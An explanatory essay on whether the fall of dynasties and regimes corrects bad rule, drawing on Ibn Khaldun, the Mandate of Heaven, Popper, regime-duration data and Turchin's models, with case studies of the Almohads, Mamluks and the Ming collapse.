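# Dynastic cycles and regime turnover as correction in political orders

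## What does it mean for the fall of a regime to correct bad rule?

In a dynastic cycle, a family takes power, governs well for a time, deteriorates and falls, and then another family repeats the pattern. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, traced the decay of ruling houses to their loss of group solidarity. Chinese writers held that Heaven grants a right to rule, the Mandate of Heaven, and withdraws it from bad rulers. Some modern social scientists expect a similar decay in all ruling elites, hereditary or not.

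If ruling houses do go bad, fall and give way to others, then political orders without elections have a way of removing bad rulers, though it is slow and usually violent. Thomas Meadows, a British observer of China, argued in *Looking at China*, a set of extracts from a book he published in 1856, that the Chinese had a right of rebellion because they could not make laws, set their own taxes or vote their rulers out. He called rebellion a "legitimate, and constitutional means of stopping arbitrary and vicious legislation and administration". He also gave a reason to expect it to remove the right rulers. In his account, the government kept enough soldiers and police to crush the risings of mere factions, but far too few to hold down a whole people that had turned against it. A rising would therefore succeed only where discontent was general.

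The events of Meadows's own time fit his neat argument rather badly. His book came out in the middle of the Taiping rebellion (1850–64). Whether one calls that a faction's failed rising, as his account would suggest, or a popular revolt that the government put down, twenty million people or more died in it, on common estimates, and the dynasty survived.

Turnover is a correction when it replaces bad rule with better rule. Whether the fall of a regime does this depends a good deal on what has fallen.

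### Leaders, regimes and states

A regime can survive the loss of its leader. The Islamic extremists who assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981 hoped to end the secular regime he led. But Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group kept ruling under the same basic rules. In *New Data Set*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compare this case with Iran in 1979, where the Shah fell and a new elite of clergy and their armed supporters arrested most of his high officials still in the country and took over their positions. When the new regime's first leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, died ten years later, Ali Khamenei succeeded him and the regime continued.

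A regime, such as the one that fell in Iran in 1979, is the group that holds power in a state, together with the rules by which it chooses leaders and policies. A dynasty is a regime in which power passes within one family, and an autocracy is a regime in which people cannot remove their leaders through free and fair elections. A regime can end without anyone becoming freer. For example, Geddes and colleagues count it as regime turnover when officers from one ethnic group oust a military government dominated by another, provided ethnicity is central to the country's politics. Soldiers still rule, but they represent different interests.

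A state is the lasting set of institutions that makes rules and raises revenue over a territory, whoever controls them. Iran's state survived the fall of the Shah. Around 1177 BC, the conventional date for a process that took decades, a network of Bronze Age states in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, including the Hittite kingdom in Anatolia. The Hittite capital had largely emptied, and no rival dynasty took over the palace and its tax rolls.

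Researchers can badly misjudge how long autocratic regimes last, and what ends them, if they count changes of leader or transitions to democracy instead of changes of regime. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime. A study that treats every fallen dictator as a fallen regime therefore makes autocratic regimes look about half as durable as they are. A study that counts only democratisation as the end of a regime makes them look twice as durable, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors had used data on unbroken spells of autocracy, which end only when a country democratises. They concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but they had shown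 only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. Crises could have toppled one dictatorship after another without ending a spell.

Records from earlier history are harder to sort. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states over roughly five thousand years. Kemp notes that an end date may mark a full collapse of institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or the replacement of one elite by another. He has marked the Chinese dynasties that fell to coups or internal warlords, but says that real collapses still need to be separated from simple changes of elite. Until someone does this, the number of states that ended is poor evidence of how often bad rulers lost power.

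### Four links between a fall and a correction

The claim that regime turnover corrects bad rule is a chain of four claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Rule deteriorates as a regime stays in power.
2. Deterioration makes the regime more likely to fall.
3. The successor governs better.
4. The gain from better government exceeds the cost of the upheaval.

For a regime's fall to count as a correction, its rule need only have been bad, and it may have been bad from the first day. Cycle theorists must also assume that regimes deteriorate over time, because otherwise they have no reason to expect each new regime to fail as the last one did.

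Knowing that a regime fell is not enough to establish any of this, including that its rule had deteriorated. A well-run kingdom can fall because it loses a war to a larger neighbour or suffers several failed harvests in a row. Regimes also sometimes fall while they are trying to improve. In the years before 1789, the ministers of Louis XVI tried to abolish the forced labour that French peasants owed on the roads and to spread taxes more evenly, and few people at the time thought the country was in decline. The monarchy still fell, and reforms that drew attention to old abuses but failed to end them may even have helped to bring it down. The written record is also a problem, because the people who describe a fallen house as depraved often work for the house that overthrew it.

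Even if the record is accurate and every fallen regime in a sample had governed badly, this would not show that bad government brought them down. To show that, one would have to compare them with the regimes that survived the same years. If the survivors governed just as badly, bad government does not explain which regimes fell. A list of collapses, however long, cannot provide this comparison because it omits the survivors.

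Whether the successor governs better is a separate question, and comparing government before and after the fall can mislead. The quality of government varies partly by luck, so if regimes tend to fall at their worst moments, an average successor will look like an improvement because it follows an unusually bad period. The old regime might have recovered by itself, for instance if an incompetent king had died and an abler brother had taken the throne. The fair comparison is between the new regime and how the old one would have governed had it survived. Nobody can observe that, so historians can only approximate it by looking at similar regimes that survived similar crises.

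Roughly, the fall of a regime is justified only if the yearly gain from better government, multiplied by the number of years the improvement lasts, exceeds the harm done in the upheaval. A small improvement that lasts a century might justify a short palace coup. It is much harder to see how it could justify a civil war that kills a tenth of the population, and the people who die in the war don't benefit from the better government. Failed revolts should be counted too, since they kill people without replacing any rulers.

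### Popper's question

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of democracy written during the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato had confused political philosophy by asking who should rule. People who start with that question will answer "the best" or "the wisest". Popper thought this answer useless, because even those who consider the question fundamental admit that rulers are not always good or wise enough, and that it is hard to find a government people can rely on to be both. He proposed asking instead how people can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In a 1988 essay for *The Economist*, *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he narrowed this to how a state should be set up so that bad rulers can be removed without bloodshed.

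Traditional monarchies put much of their effort into choosing rulers and officials well, by educating heirs or by holding competitive examinations like the Chinese ones that Meadows admired. Such methods may work for a long time, but even if a system of succession produces a decent ruler nine times in ten, the chance of ten reigns without a bad one is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A bad ruler eventually comes, and it then matters whether anyone can stop him. Democracy Digest's *China's 'bad emperor' returns* reports that Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the same point about China. He argues that a dictatorship with few checks can do remarkable things under a good emperor but has no effective way to restrain a bad one.

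Popper sorted governments by this test alone. The ruled can dismiss some governments without bloodshed, for example at a general election, but can remove others only by a successful revolution, which he took to mean "in most cases, not at all". He called the first kind democracy and the second tyranny, though he said his argument did not depend on these names. Dynastic replacement clearly belongs with the second kind.

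His "not at all" is compatible with theories on which such regimes fall again and again. Geddes and colleagues record autocracies that ended in popular uprisings, insurgencies and lost elections, but also in military coups, foreign invasions and rule changes made by the ruling elite. The ruled need have no part in a coup or an invasion. Autocratic regimes could therefore fall often, and we could still learn very little from their falls about what their subjects thought of them.

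Popper believed that every ruler had faced some check on his power. Even the most powerful tyrant, he wrote in *The Open Society*, depends on his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen, and has to make concessions to them and play one group off against another. Popper expected this to hold as long as no single man could gather enough physical force to dominate everyone else. This dependence gives the tyrant's helpers a kind of check on him, but their complaints may differ from those of his subjects.

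He also thought that the prospect of removal improves rule even before a government falls. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for *Der Spiegel* (1987), he argued that any government that people can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and that it loses this incentive once it knows they cannot easily do so. This complicates the four-link test. If fear of rebellion made emperors govern better, some of the benefit would show up in dynasties that never fell, and a study of fallen ones would miss it. But a threat that may take generations to arrive may not discipline the current ruler, and it seems much weaker than an election every four or five years.

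Popper defends democracy because it allows people to remove rulers without bloodshed, not because it ensures better successors. He did not claim that voters choose well or that an elected government's policies will be wiser than a benevolent tyrant's, and he conceded that a majority can vote to abolish its own democratic institutions. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, applies the same standard to defend a system that only selects rulers by competitive elections. Elections mainly make governments easier to remove. When removal takes only a day of voting, even a small improvement is worth having, and people who have chosen badly can try again in a few years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he gave little thought to the design of democratic institutions, beyond urging checks and balances and preferring two-party systems, in which voters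 can more easily see whom to blame.

### The hazard rate

Testing whether deterioration brings regimes down requires a measure of how likely a regime is to fall at each point in its life. The usual measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime or state still standing will end in the next year. If 1,000 regimes begin together and face a constant hazard of 4% a year, 40 fall in the first year and about 38 of the remaining 960 fall in the second. The number of falls shrinks every year because fewer regimes are left, while the risk to each survivor stays the same.

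A constant hazard of 4% a year implies an average life of 25 years. Let *L* be the average life, with the year in which a regime falls counted as a full year. Every regime then lasts at least one year, and has a 96% chance of surviving that year with an average of *L* years still ahead of it. So *L* = 1 + 0.96*L*, which gives 0.04*L* = 1 and *L* = 25. Engineers use the same rule for machine parts. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the mean life under a constant failure rate as 1 divided by the rate, and the median as about 0.693 divided by the rate.

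For a hazard of 4%, the median lifespan is about 17 years, well below the average, because a few very long-lived regimes pull the average up. Of the original 1,000 regimes, about 360 would still stand after 25 years, 130 after 50 and 17 after a century. Those 17 need not have governed better than the rest, because with a constant hazard some regimes last a hundred years by luck.

The same arithmetic applies to modern regimes. Geddes and colleagues estimate a yearly hazard of about 2% for autocratic monarchies and roughly 5% for the ouster of an individual monarch, leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions. If those rates held steady, a monarchy would last 50 years on average, and a monarch who faced no other danger would last 20. Military regimes end at about 13% a year, which implies an average of under eight years. A military regime that took power in a bloody coup and then governed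 better would therefore have, on average, less than eight years to make up for the deaths it caused. A yearly hazard of one in ten thousand would imply an average life of ten thousand years. That would be lock-in, in which an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

A constant hazard also means that a regime's age does not affect how much longer it can expect to last. At a 4% hazard, a regime that has stood for a century can expect another 25 years, just as a new one can. If rule deteriorates with time and deterioration brings regimes down, the hazard should rise with a regime's age, other things being equal.

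## Why did Ibn Khaldun think every dynasty decays?

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) spent much of his life working for unstable dynasties. He grew up in Tunis, which in the 1340s went through the Black Death and an occupation by the Marinids, the Berber dynasty that ruled Morocco. According to AramcoWorld (2006), he left at 20 for Fez, the Marinid capital, where the court offered him a secretarial post, and he changed employers often after that, partly because few of them held power securely. He wrote the *Muqaddimah*, or "Introduction", in 1377. According to Leezenberg's *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima, 1377* (2024), it is the opening part of a much longer chronicle, mainly of North African Muslim dynasties.

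Ibn Khaldun argued that a group needs strong solidarity to seize power, and that ruling wears this solidarity away. He thought this process was as natural and as hard to cure as ageing.

### How a group wins power and loses it

Ibn Khaldun called this solidarity asabiyya. It makes people willing to fight and die for each other. He thought it came mainly from kinship, but he regarded pedigrees as largely imaginary and useful only because they bring people into close contact. Clients, allies and people who grew up together could share it too.

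Ibn Khaldun expected group solidarity, which he called asabiyya, to be strongest in the desert and the mountains. A tribe there has no walls or garrison, so its members survive only if their relatives will defend them. Townspeople leave their defence to the government, and he believed that living under laws enforced by punishment also made them timid.

Within a tribe, one family has to be strong enough to bring the others under its leadership. At first, its chief's followers respect him, but he cannot compel them. As the tribe defeats its neighbours, it absorbs their fighters until it is as strong as the ruling dynasty. If that dynasty is still vigorous, the tribe usually ends up in its service, and the pay may weaken it. If the dynasty is failing, the tribe replaces it. A shared religion helps because it reduces rivalries within the group, but Ibn Khaldun was critical of preachers who rebelled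 without a cohesive group behind them, and observed that most of them were killed.

Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty began to decay soon after it won power. The new ruler's relatives helped to win the throne and have nearly as good a claim to it as he does. He wants to rule alone, partly out of pride and partly because a government with several heads may collapse from infighting. So he shuts his relatives out of office and promotes clients who owe everything to him. Eventually he or one of his heirs starts killing relatives. These steps may make the ruler safer from his cousins, which is perhaps why Ibn Khaldun thought them unavoidable. But they also replace people who would have died for the dynasty with hired men who seldom would.

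Luxury then weakens the dynasty further. The founders' grandchildren grow up in palaces. They can still ride and handle weapons, but they lack the courage and toughness that made their grandparents feared. Ibn Khaldun also reasoned that if tax revenue is fixed and soldiers need higher pay to support expensive habits, the army must shrink. A ruler with 100,000 dinars a year can pay 10,000 soldiers 10 dinars each, but only 5,000 soldiers if each expects 20.

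Ibn Khaldun thought that a dynasty short of money made matters worse by raising taxes. A young dynasty has few needs and taxes lightly, so people farm and trade with energy, and low rates bring in a large revenue. Later rulers raise the rates and add duties on goods at the markets and city gates. Farmers and merchants keep so little of what they earn that many give up. Revenue falls, and the ruler raises rates again. He may also go into business himself, forcing merchants to sell to him cheaply and buy from him at high prices, which ruins the people who pay most of his taxes.

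The dynasty then loses control of its outer provinces first, when governors there stop obeying or a new tribe begins to attack. Ibn Khaldun expected the tribe to win slowly, because most people obey an established dynasty out of habit even when its army is weak. He thought a dynasty with no asabiyya left could survive for a long time on habit and hired troops if nobody challenged it.

### Three generations, four generations and five stages

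Ibn Khaldun estimated that a dynasty rarely lasts longer than three generations of 40 years each, or 120 years. The first generation keeps the toughness of desert life, and its members share the glory. In the second, one man takes the glory for himself and the others get used to obeying him, though they remember how their parents lived and hope to live that way again. The third generation has forgotten that life. Its members still look like warriors on parade, but they cannot defend themselves, so the ruler has to find others to defend them.

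Ibn Khaldun's figure of 40 years per generation has a weak basis. He took it from the years the Israelites spent wandering in the desert, which he read as the time needed for a generation raised in servitude to die out and a freer one to grow up. He also matched the total for three generations to the 120 years that physicians and astrologers gave as the natural span of a human life. But he called 40 years the average length of a life, which conflicts with his own estimate that Muslims live 60 to 70 years.

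Ibn Khaldun's claim that prestige lasts four generations is about families, including those that never rule. The man who builds a family's standing knows how much effort that took. His son learns from him directly, but his grandson can only imitate them. The great-grandson believes that people respect him for his birth, treats his followers with contempt, and loses them to another branch of the same group. Leadership can therefore leave a family while the wider group keeps power. Ibn Khaldun allowed that some families last into a fifth or sixth generation, though in decline.

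He also divided a dynasty's life into five stages, according to how its rulers behave. In the first, the ruler seizes power and shares it with his people. In the second, he excludes his kin from it. The third is a period of leisure, in which the ruler builds monuments, keeps good accounts and pays the army on time. In the fourth, the ruler copies his predecessors and is afraid to change anything. In the fifth, he squanders the treasury, gives important offices to unqualified favourites and drives away the men who served his ancestors. The best-run years come in the middle, after solidarity has begun to weaken, so good administration doesn't prove that a dynasty is sound.

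### The Almohads, 1147–1269

In the 1120s a preacher named Ibn Tumart united Berber tribes in the High Atlas mountains against the Almoravids, who ruled Morocco and much of Muslim Spain. The Almoravids had come out of the Sahara two generations earlier, and by the end of their rule they relied partly on Christian mercenaries. Ibn Tumart's successor, Abd al-Mu'min, captured their capital, Marrakesh, in 1147 and founded the Almohad dynasty.

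Abd al-Mu'min's next moves resembled Ibn Khaldun's second stage. In the 1150s he secured the succession for his own son and gave provinces to his other sons, passing over Ibn Tumart's family and the mountain chiefs who had brought the movement to power. He also brought in Arab tribes from further east as soldiers. His great-grandson lost a decisive battle to the Christian kingdoms of Spain at Las Navas de Tolosa in 1212. Rival claimants fought over the throne from 1224, and around 1230 one of them took Marrakesh with cavalry lent by the king of Castile. The Marinids, who had been herders on the eastern edge of Morocco, took Fez in 1248 and Marrakesh in 1269.

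The Almohads held Marrakesh for 122 years, and their great defeat came in the fourth generation, almost exactly as the theory predicts. But Abd al-Mu'min's grandson won a major victory over Castile at Alarcos in 1195, when the third generation should have been helpless. The dynasties before and after the Almohads also fit the predicted lifespan badly. The Almoravids held Marrakesh for under 80 years after founding it around 1070. The Marinids lasted almost 200 years after taking it, and their last sultan was killed in 1465 in an uprising by the people of Fez, with no conquering tribe involved.

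### Better rulers or only stronger ones?

Ibn Khaldun was clear that new dynasties win because they are stronger, but it is harder to say whether he also thought they were better. He wrote that groups rising to power are generous, keep their promises and listen to the complaints of the weak, and he took these qualities as a sign that God had chosen them to rule. A young dynasty also taxes lightly and respects property. By his account, the benefits build up over two generations as farming expands and the population grows, and famine and plague come near the end of the dynasty.

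Elsewhere in the book, Ibn Khaldun says that Bedouin conquerors wreck whatever they take. They pull down houses for stones to prop up their cooking pots and poles to hold up their tents, make craftsmen work for nothing, and care about crime only as a source of fines. He blamed them for the ruin of Yemen and much of Iraq. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, although he thought religion could restrain such conquerors and make them capable rulers.

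At best, this correction is temporary. The new rulers improve on the old ones because they are still poor and still need their followers, but power soon makes them richer and less dependent on those followers. Ibn Khaldun also did not weigh the better decades against the deaths in the war that brought them. In his account, the dynasty's subjects have almost no say in the process. Their suffering under bad rule weakens the dynasty by reducing its revenue, but another armed group decides when it ends.

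Ibn Khaldun retold one story in which a bad government improves without falling. A Persian king had given farms to his courtiers, who neither worked them nor paid tax. His chief priest told him that an owl had asked for twenty ruined villages as a wedding gift, and that her suitor had promised a thousand if the king stayed on the throne. The king returned the farms to their owners, and the country recovered. The story is hard to reconcile with Ibn Khaldun's view that nobody can cure an old dynasty. He argued that custom prevents rulers from reforming. A ruler who gives up silk and ceremony looks mad, and he also encourages his subjects to defy him, because by then display has replaced real strength.

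### The Mamluks of Egypt

Ibn Khaldun thought a ruler could delay his dynasty's decline by recruiting outside soldiers who were still used to hardship, and even wrote that this could give the dynasty a new life. But he also treated a ruler's turn to outsiders as a symptom of fatal illness, since it meant that the ruler's own people had become his enemies. Both views can be true because outsiders bring toughness but have no particular reason to be loyal.

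In Egypt he found a regime that seemed to have solved this problem. The Mamluks were slave soldiers, mostly Turks at first, whom dealers bought as non-Muslim youths on the steppe and sold to the sultan and his officers. Ibn Khaldun's chronicle, in a passage translated by Petry in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, describes how the buyers housed the recruits in barracks, had them taught the Quran, and trained them with bow, sword and lance until they were ready to die for their masters. The masters then raised their pay and gave them grants, and a few of them became sultans. He described the recruits as "cured by slavery". Because new recruits kept arriving, the regime did not have to depend on soldiers who had grown up in comfort.

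The arrangement was dangerous for the soldiers' owners. The Mamluks got their start when al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Saladin's dynasty, imported more than a thousand of them as a bodyguard. After he died in 1249, they overthrew his heir and took Egypt. Petry writes that few regimes managed to confine slave soldiers to military work, and that some rulers became figureheads for their own slaves.

The Mamluk regime lasted from 1250 to 1517, more than twice Ibn Khaldun's 120 years. That counts against his claim that decay is inevitable, but it supports much of his reasoning about the cause. If soldiers weaken because they grow up in luxury, replacing them with people who did not should prolong a regime, and here it apparently did. The ruling families fared worse. The descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held the throne for about a century, with short breaks, from 1279 until 1382, when a Mamluk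 named Barquq pushed them aside. Ibn Khaldun arrived in Egypt that year, and Barquq made him a senior judge.

The system that kept the Mamluk regime in power for so long also led to frequent fights over the throne and depended on a foreign supply of slaves. The regime ended when the Ottomans invaded with better firearms. An energetic cavalry regime might have lost the same war, though Ibn Khaldun's followers could call the defeat a sign of senility.

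### Turchin's equations

Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, turned part of this theory into equations in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He is now better known for his work on elite overproduction. The earlier model, as Cheon and Poghosyan (2015) restate it in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, follows a realm's size, *A*, and its asabiyya, *S*, which runs from 0 to 1:

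d*A*/d*t* = *cSA*(1 − *A*/*h*) − *a*

d*S*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *A*/2*b*)*S*(1 − *S*)

The first equation describes how fast territory grows. Growth is faster when solidarity is high, slows as the realm approaches the largest size its resources allow, *h*, and is offset by a steady loss, *a*. The constants *c* and *r* set the pace of territorial growth and of changes in solidarity. In the second equation, solidarity grows while the realm is smaller than 2*b* and shrinks once it is larger. Turchin's idea was that people stay united near a hostile border but not in a safe interior. The threshold is 2*b* if the growth rate of solidarity is highest at the border, falls in a straight line to zero at a depth *b*, and is negative beyond that. The average rate over a territory of depth *A* is then *r*(1 − *A*/2*b*).

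Suppose that *h* = 1, *c* = 1, *a* = 0.03, *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25, and that a realm starts with a territory of 0.2 and solidarity of 0.3. Both rise at first. Solidarity peaks at about 0.38, when the territory reaches 0.4. The realm keeps expanding because solidarity, though falling, is still high enough to win more land than it loses. Territory peaks at about 0.73, and by then solidarity is down to 0.15. Solidarity starts to recover only when the territory has shrunk below 0.4 again. By then solidarity is about 0.02, far too low to stop the losses, and the realm disappears.

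Even in Turchin's model, a state need not decay if its borders keep most of its people united. Territory and solidarity can balance when the state's size is 2*b*. With the numbers above, this balance is unstable, and any small disturbance grows. Cheon and Poghosyan show that it becomes stable if 2*b* is more than half of *h*. A state that starts near the balance then settles there, because losing some land makes expansion easier and the state recovers.

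A single realm in this model rises and falls only once. To produce a succession of empires, Turchin placed many groups on a grid and let them fight. *Model 12*, an online tutorial, rebuilds this simulation. Groups that border a different empire gain solidarity, while groups in the interior lose 10% of theirs at each step. An attacker's strength depends on its empire's size and average solidarity, and declines with distance from the empire's centre. An empire dissolves if its average solidarity falls below 0.003. *Model 12* notes that Turchin chose the formulas partly for mathematical convenience.

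*Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model*, a published copy of the simulation, describes the model as essentially a formalisation of Ibn Khaldun's theory. That seems to overstate the resemblance, because the model has no jealous ruler, luxury or taxes, and solidarity decays because an empire has grown large, whatever its age. The model also doesn't limit decline to three generations. Solidarity decays by 10% a step, so an interior group that starts at 0.1 takes 34 steps to reach the collapse threshold. The simulation shows that gaining solidarity at borders and losing it in safety can be enough to make empires rise and fall, but it isn't evidence that real empires rose and fell for this reason.

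### Objections

The theory seems to need a supply of tough, united tribes living close to rich cities, which North Africa had and many places did not. Ibn Khaldun partly conceded this. He thought Egypt and Syria were easy to govern because they no longer had tribes that could rebel. His defenders can reply that his "desert" people included mountain villagers such as the first Almohads, and that a frontier need not be nomadic. Nomadic frontiers do seem to matter, though. In a 2009 article, *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin surveyed more than sixty very large empires before 1800 and found that over 90% of them arose in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. This is good evidence that steppe and desert frontiers help to create empires, but it does little to show whether the empires then lost their solidarity, or fell because they lost it.

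Some dynasties lasted far longer than 120 years. The Abbasid caliphs reigned for about five centuries, and the Ottoman dynasty for more than six, from around 1300 to 1922. Ibn Khaldun explained the Abbasids' survival by arguing that large dynasties take longer to die because they lose one province at a time, and that for much of their history the caliphs were figureheads for Turkish and Persian soldiers. The Ottomans are harder to explain because their sultans held real power for centuries. For a long time they staffed their army and government with boys taken from Christian villages, and new sultans had their brothers killed to prevent civil war. A follower of Ibn Khaldun might say that taking the boys renewed the supply of loyal soldiers, much as the Mamluks renewed theirs. But Ibn Khaldun expected a ruler's attacks on his own kin to destroy a dynasty, and killing the brothers may have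 helped the Ottoman dynasty survive.

Cheon and Poghosyan try to explain long-lived empires by adding a third variable to Turchin's equations that represents the religion, learning and culture a state builds up after its first conquests. In their model, a state can rise a second time, or stabilize and last, as they think ancient Egypt and Byzantium did. They did not fit the model to historical data, and an extra variable makes it easier to match almost any history.

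The dating is also flexible. The Almohads lasted 122 years if one counts from the capture of Marrakesh, but nearly 150 from the start of Ibn Tumart's revolt. Ibn Khaldun's word *dawla* can mean a dynasty or a state. He allowed "a few" years more or less, and made an exception for dynasties that nobody attacks. He also wrote that a ruler who reorganises a shrinking realm is in a way founding a new one, which would let a defender of his theory restart the count whenever a dynasty lasts too long.

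Historians can test the theory more fairly by treating the 120 years as a rough guess and focusing on the mechanism. They need to measure how strong a group's asabiyya was before the fighting started, because if winning is the only evidence that a group had more of it, no outcome could disprove the theory. They could check how many commanders still came from the founding tribe, how much of the army was hired, or how often soldiers deserted, and compare dynasties that fell with others that survived the same years.

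## Did Chinese dynasties follow a cycle?

Ibn Khaldun explained why new dynasties are stronger than the ones they replace, and Chinese writers claimed that new dynasties are also better. The idea goes back to the Zhou, who lived on the western edge of the Shang kingdom and overthrew it around 1046 BC. To justify taking the throne from a king they had served, they appealed to the Mandate of Heaven. They accused the last Shang king of drunkenness and cruelty, and said that Heaven, the highest power in their religion, had passed his right to rule to them.

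The Zhou also cited a precedent, claiming that the Shang had come to power in the same way, by overthrowing a dynasty called the Xia after it produced a tyrant. Archaeologists have yet to confirm that the Xia existed, and no known inscription on early Zhou bronzes mentions it. The precedent was awkward for the Zhou kings because it implied that they could lose the mandate as the Shang had.

The Mandate of Heaven is an explicit theory of correction. It holds that a dynasty falls because it rules badly, and that the founder of the next one wins because he deserves to rule. Unlike Ibn Khaldun's theory, it sets no limit on how long a dynasty can last if its rulers keep behaving well.

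### Mencius on removing a tyrant

In *Liang Hui Wang II*, a chapter of his collected sayings on the Chinese Text Project, the fourth-century BC Confucian philosopher Mencius defended the overthrow of the Shang to King Xuan of Qi. The king asked whether a minister may kill his sovereign. Mencius answered that someone who tramples on benevolence and righteousness is a "mere fellow", and that he had heard of the killing of such a fellow but not of the killing of a sovereign. On this view, a tyrant stops being a king before anyone removes him.

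In another exchange, Mencius asked the king what a traveller should do about a friend who had let the traveller's family starve while looking after them. The king said the traveller should drop him. Mencius asked about a chief judge who could not control his officers, and the king said he should be dismissed. Mencius then asked what should happen if the whole kingdom was badly governed. The king looked around and changed the subject.

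Mencius did not give everyone a right to revolt. Elsewhere in the book, he says that ministers from the ruler's own family may depose him if he keeps ignoring their warnings, but that other ministers should resign. He treated the feelings of ordinary people mainly as evidence of what Heaven wanted.

The theory is circular unless something other than defeat can show that a dynasty has lost the mandate. If losing the war is the only sign, then every loser has lost the mandate, however well he governed, as in the Chinese saying that the winner becomes king and the loser becomes a bandit. Rulers could also fake the signs. Wang Mang, a minister who took the throne from the Han dynasty in AD 9, publicised fabricated omens in his favour. After rebels killed him in 23 and a Han prince restored the dynasty, historians remembered him as a usurper.

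Mencius partly avoided this problem by asking whether the conquered people welcomed their new ruler. When Qi's army conquered the neighbouring state of Yan in fifty days, King Xuan suspected that Heaven was behind so quick a victory. Mencius told him to annex Yan only if its people were pleased. The people of Yan had met the soldiers with food and drink, hoping to escape their own ruler. But the army then killed and imprisoned people and pulled down Yan's ancestral temple. Mencius urged the king to free the prisoners, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler, and withdraw. The king kept his army there, and Yan revolted.

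So Mencius could say that a winner had no right to rule, which is impossible under the circular version of the theory. His test is hard to apply, though, because people have good reasons to bring food to an invading army whether or not they welcome it.

Natural disasters, which many Chinese took as signs of Heaven's displeasure, are even less useful as a test. According to *Climate and China's Dynastic Cycles*, the histories record notable famines in 826 of dynastic China's 2,117 years (39%). If famine years had fallen at random, any five-year period would have had a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.61⁵). Famines cluster, so the true figure is lower, but a historian looking for a bad omen shortly before a dynasty fell would usually find one.

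### From bad emperors to bad tax rolls

In the traditional cycle, a vigorous founder unites the country and governs frugally. His successors enjoy a long peace, but later emperors leave their work to favourites and palace eunuchs. Officials grow corrupt, disaster strikes, and a rebel or invader founds the next dynasty. The official histories follow this pattern closely, but from the Tang dynasty (618–907) onwards the government wrote them, and each major dynasty usually commissioned the history of the one before it.

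Modern historians have offered a more material version of the theory, which doesn't assume that anyone's character changes. A new dynasty usually takes over after a war that has killed many people and left land empty. It registers the land, taxes it lightly and repairs the dykes and canals. The population grows and farms get smaller. Meanwhile, powerful families use legal exemptions or bribe clerks to get their land off the tax rolls.

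Suppose a county owes 10,000 ounces of silver on 100,000 acres, or a tenth of an ounce per acre. If rich families remove 40,000 acres from the rolls and the total stays the same, the tax on each remaining acre rises to a sixth of an ounce, two-thirds more than before. Because the rent costs less than the tax, some peasants then sign their land over to an exempt family and become its tenants, which raises the rate again for everyone else.

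Eventually the government cannot collect enough tax to maintain its dykes and granaries or pay its soldiers on time, so a drought it could once have managed turns into a famine and then a revolt. Huang Zongxi, a scholar who lived through the fall of the Ming dynasty, noticed that even tax reforms made matters worse in the long run. Reformers merged many small levies into a single tax, and later governments forgot what the tax already included and imposed the small levies again.

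### The fall of the Ming, 1644

The Ming dynasty, which took power in 1368, fits much of this account. Its founder, Zhu Yuanzhang, granted permanent stipends to his male descendants, who numbered in the tens of thousands by 1600. In 1562 the official Lin Run complained that the stipends came to 8.5 million measures of grain a year, while the capital received only 4 million. Landowners with official rank hid their own land from tax collectors or sheltered other people's land from taxation.

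The minister Zhang Juzheng, who ran the government from 1572 to 1582, nearly reversed the decline. He ordered a new land survey, made officials collect overdue taxes and filled the treasury. After Zhang died, the Wanli emperor confiscated his family's property and abandoned much of his programme.

From 1618 the Ming were at war with the Manchus, a people on their north-eastern border, and paid for it with new land taxes. Drought and famine hit the north-western province of Shaanxi in the late 1620s, and starving peasants and unpaid soldiers formed rebel armies. One rebel leader, Li Zicheng, had reportedly worked for the government's courier service until the court cut it to save money. The government raised taxes again to fight the rebels, and Li won followers by promising to end the taxes.

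In April 1644 Li reached Beijing, where the garrison had gone months without full pay and an epidemic had recently killed many people. The Chongzhen emperor hanged himself on a hill behind his palace. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then let the Manchus through a pass in the Great Wall, and together they defeated Li, who had held the capital for about six weeks. The Manchus stayed and ruled China as the Qing dynasty. They claimed they had taken the mandate from Li, not from the Ming.

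This supports the material cycle better than the moral one. The last Ming emperor worked hard, but he was suspicious and went through about fifty chief ministers in seventeen years. Even Li's proclamation conceded that he was not an especially bad ruler. The history that the Qing commissioned repeated the view that the Ming had really fallen because of the Wanli emperor, who had died 24 years earlier, but historians who can look back that far can always find a bad emperor to blame.

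Tax exemptions may not have been the main weakness either. The historian Ray Huang argued that the Ming taxed too little overall to pay for a modern army or even a competent civil service. The outcome also depended partly on the war with the Manchus. Government troops had nearly destroyed Li's force in 1638, when a Manchu raid forced the court to recall its best commanders to defend the capital.

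The overthrow brought some relief, since the Qing cancelled most of the emergency taxes, at least on paper. But the rebels who had promised relief did not deliver it. Li's men tortured Beijing's officials for money, and the Qing, who came from outside the country, won after a war that killed millions.

### Farmers, bandits and rulers

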